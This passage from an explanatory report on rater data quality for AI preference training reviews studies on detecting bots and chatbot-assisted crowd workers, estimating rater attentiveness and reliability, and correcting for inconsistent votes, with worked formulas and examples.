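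A 2026 preprint, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, examined the more extreme case of software completing the whole task without a person. Among 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms, the researchers detected automated agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer on every other platform. Most of the detected agents resembled older scripted bots, which give poor answers. Differences in quality between the platforms' human respondents mattered several times more than either agents or people using chatbots for help.

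Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that, in a trial, Prolific's detector caught all 125 surveys that AI systems had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people had. That is reassuring, but Prolific funded the study and employs two of its authors. Outside researchers can't check the result because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool.

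Researchers who hire crowd workers often don't know how common chatbot use is in their own data. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed chatbot use. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it, which suggests that some of the others had missed it. Many relied on writing style or completion time to detect it. Companies that supply paid raters have the same problem. Fast Company reports that one of them, Outlier, has taken steps against workers who use chatbots to write answers meant to come from humans.

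Nearly all of this evidence concerns written answers, but a preference comparison is a single click, with no style to examine and few keystrokes to count. Checking whether raters agree with each other may even help the cheaters, since two people who copy the same chatbot will agree.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way round this. The employer asks a chatbot to judge the same items, then checks whether two raters agree in ways that the chatbot's choices don't explain. For example, in 100 comparisons where the chatbot prefers answer A, two honest raters might both choose A in 60, both choose B in 20 and disagree in 20, so they agree 80% of the time. Each chooses A 70% of the time, so one rater's choice on one item should match the other's choice on a different item 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The score is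 the difference, 22 points, which comes from both raters responding to something in the answers that the chatbot's choice doesn't capture. A rater who copies the chatbot chooses A every time, so that rater matches a colleague equally often on the same item and on different ones, and scores zero.

The researchers tested this on 10,461 preference comparisons by replacing some of the real raters with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, some answered at random and some nearly always gave the most common answer. The new score ranked a randomly chosen real rater above a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time, compared with 68% for a standard method that estimates each rater's error rate, 65% for simple agreement and 50% for guessing. In the worst tenth of the simulations, simple agreement scored 40% or less, so it usually ranked the cheaters above the real raters.

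The method works best when the employer uses the same chatbot as the cheaters, but real workers could use any of several. An honest rater whose taste matches the chatbot's would also get a low score.

### Judging users by their votes

Most of these checks don't work on lay users, because they choose their own prompts. They also rarely see the same answers as anyone else, so there are usually no other ratings to compare theirs with. Having experts check each vote would remove the advantage of free feedback.

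Cai and Li propose a check that needs only the votes. The company shows each user two answers from two different models, one of which is known to be stronger. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often than not, while people who click at random should choose it half the time. If *p* is the share of people who would prefer the stronger model's answer, and *h* is a user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, the chance that the user chooses it is

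P = 1/2 + h(p − 1/2)

With *p* at 0.7, a user with an attentiveness of 0.9 chooses the stronger model 68% of the time, and one with an attentiveness of 0.1 chooses it 52% of the time. Suppose half of users are of each type. Someone who chooses the stronger model 14 times in 20 has a 79% chance of being attentive. Someone who chooses it 4 times in 5 has only a 66% chance, even though that is a higher rate, because a careless person can easily get 4 out of 5 by luck.

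In practice, the company doesn't know how many users are attentive or how attentive they are. Cai and Li estimate both with expectation-maximization. The method starts with a guess about the two types of user and uses it to calculate each user's chance of being attentive, as above. Using those chances as weights, it then finds the description of the two types that best fits the votes. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

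As an example of one round, suppose three users choose the stronger model 14 times in 20, 4 times in 5 and 8 times in 20. Under the starting guess, their chances of being attentive are 79%, 66% and 6%. These average 50%, so the estimated share of attentive users stays at about half. When each user's votes are weighted by these chances, attentive users choose the stronger model about 70% of the time. This raises their estimated attentiveness from 0.9 to 0.99, which is where the next round starts.

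The votes alone aren't enough to estimate *p*. If users choose one model 60% of the time, they could be fully attentive, with *p* at 0.6, or very inattentive (*h* = 0.2), with models so unequal that *p* is 1. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen comparisons to estimate *p*. The method therefore still depends on a small panel of experts, whose tastes help define what counts as attentive. With 50 comparisons, the estimate of *p* would typically be off by six or seven percentage points.

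Finally, the company ranks users by their estimated attentiveness and drops the votes of the lowest-ranked. Cai and Li tested this with 400 simulated users who each cast 50 votes. They trained a small model on the votes of the top 80% of users. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original for each of three pairs of models that supplied the answers.

| Chance that an attentive user prefers the first model | Trained on all votes | Trained after filtering | Trained after filtering by true attentiveness |
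|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped when one model was clearly stronger. It made no difference when the two were equal, because attentive and careless users then vote in the same proportions. In four tests with different prompts and kinds of user, the gains ranged from 1 to 6 percentage points.

A large gap between the models makes careless users easier to spot, but users then see more bad answers, and Cai and Li cite earlier research in which very unequal pairs made poorer training data.

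The method also needs more votes than most users give. In the example where *p* is 0.7, the company would need to see someone choose the stronger model in about 32 of 45 votes to be 95% sure that they are attentive. Chatbot Arena's early users averaged fewer than three votes each.

### When disagreement looks like carelessness

The formula gives the user who chose the stronger model 8 times in 20 only a 6% chance of being attentive. But this user could be careful and have unusual taste. Perhaps the stronger model writes long, friendly answers and this user wants short, dry ones. The formula assumes that an attentive user chooses the stronger model about 14 times in 20 and a careless one about 10 times, and 8 is closer to 10. A user who split their votes evenly, as someone choosing at random would on average, would get a higher chance, 20%.

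The mistake comes from assuming that *p* is the same for everyone. If the company knew that people with this user's tastes prefer the stronger model only 40% of the time, the same 8 votes in 20 would imply a 58% chance of being attentive. A user who asks only easy questions may also look careless, however closely they read, because both models give them equally good answers. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account.

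Their main results can't show how many dissenters the filter would remove, because the simulation had none. A single reward model determined what every attentive user preferred, so only inattention could make users vote differently. Among real users, the filter would remove some of the people whose preferences the company knows least about.

When several raters judge the same items, their agreement helps distinguish carelessness from an unusual view, because careless raters agree with others only by chance, while raters who share an unusual view agree with each other. In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) use these patterns to weight raters who compare short clips of simulated robots.

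For example, suppose three raters are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The first two agree on 66% of items, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 54%. A rater's reliability here is twice their accuracy minus 1, which gives 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. For any two raters, twice their agreement minus 1 equals the product of their reliabilities, so the three pairs give 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. An employer who knows the agreement rates but none of the correct answers can therefore calculate the first rater's reliability as √(0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08) = 0.8.

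If votes are weighted in proportion to reliability, the first rater outvotes the other two, and the result is right 90% of the time, compared with 83% for a simple majority. *Crowd-PrefRL* estimates the weights from all pairs of raters at once, using the main pattern in how their votes vary together (the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix).

Chhan and colleagues simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 raters, mostly with error rates between 15% and 40%. Robots trained on the weighted votes usually did better than those trained on majority votes, especially when some raters were much more accurate than others. The method assumes that most of the crowd wants the same thing. A minority with a different goal can show up as a separate cluster in the weights, which lets a developer investigate them instead of treating them as careless, but the combined vote still follows the majority.

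Some models also account for other causes of wrong answers. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes one called GLAD, which estimates each item's difficulty as well as each rater's ability, so it doesn't underrate people for missing difficult items. Accounting for difficulty matters for preference data because even careful people change their minds about close calls.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) allows each group of raters to have its own right answer. The model assumes that on each item a rater either gives their group's answer or answers without regard to it, and it estimates how often each rater does the latter. In a test on 150 simulated raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, the correlation between estimated and true reliability was 0.81. It was 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes one right answer for everybody. An employer using MACE could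 mistake good raters who disagree for poor ones.

Recovering a small group's views still takes many labels per item. Five labels per item were enough to recover the minority's views with 92% accuracy when it made up 30% of raters, but even 15 were too few when it made up 10%. On real data, *NUTMEG* improved predictions of which texts people would find polite but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues think opinions about offensiveness may not have followed the demographic groups they used. The model also requires each rater's group as input, and it treats a person who disagrees with their own group as unreliable.

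### Estimating people's settled answers

Asking a person the same question again is a more direct test, since someone with an unusual but firm view should give the same answer. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses repeated items to estimate a person's "primary label", the answer they would give most often if they judged an item many times without remembering their earlier answers.

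They first convert the rate at which people contradict themselves into an error rate *e*, with the same formula as in the retests of chatbot answers. Then they correct the recorded votes. For a choice between two options,

settled share = (recorded share − e) / (1 − 2e)

and any negative result becomes zero.

In the example at the start of this section, the first group gave A 74% of its votes and had an error rate of 10%, so its settled share is (0.74 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 80%. The second group's is (0.38 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 20%. The average is 50%, so the correction restores the tie without removing any raters. But the correction needs a separate error rate for each group. If the developer applied the average error rate of 20% to the pooled vote, the result would be (0.56 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 60%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 56%.

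The correction can also erase a small minority's view. If 10% of raters find a comment toxic and the estimated error rate is 12%, the formula puts the settled share at zero, even if all of those raters would give the same answer again. Gordon and colleagues reduce this risk by estimating separate error rates for items with different levels of disagreement, because people rarely contradict themselves on easy items.

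Gordon and colleagues used the method to test the best a classifier could do. On a popular dataset of online comments, developers had reported scores of 0.95 for detecting toxicity, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A hypothetical classifier that always matched the majority verdict scored only 0.73 when compared with each person's estimated settled answer. So much disagreement remained after allowing for inconsistency, and better quality control would not have removed it.

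### Repeating a few items

The cheapest safeguard for paid raters is to show each of them a few comparisons twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. This is a better way to tell firm dissent from random clicking than checking whether a rater agrees with colleagues. It won't catch raters who copy a chatbot, since the chatbot will usually make the same choice both times.

An employer can learn much more about a group than about any one person from a small set of repeated comparisons. Suppose a rater gives the same answer on 14 of 20 repeats. Allowing for chance, that person's error rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 50%, which is a poor basis for firing them. If 50 raters with the same match rate each repeat 20 comparisons, the group's error rate probably lies between 16% and 21%, which is precise enough to correct the group's share of the vote.

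Nobody seems to have shown that repeated items lead to a better reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent half of raters changed up to 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm, but they did not train a model on the new verdicts. They also did not determine how much checking a developer would need to do to improve the data noticeably. The benefit may be small when errors are random, since Meta's reward models learned about as well from single labels as from unanimous ones. It should be larger when one group makes more errors than another, as in the example of the two groups.

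A developer could test ways of handling inconsistent raters by collecting one set of comparisons with repeats and training three reward models on it. The first would use every vote, the second would leave out inconsistent raters, and the third would keep everyone but correct each group's votes for that group's error rate. The developer could then test all three on new comparisons that people had judged the same way twice, and report the results separately for each group.
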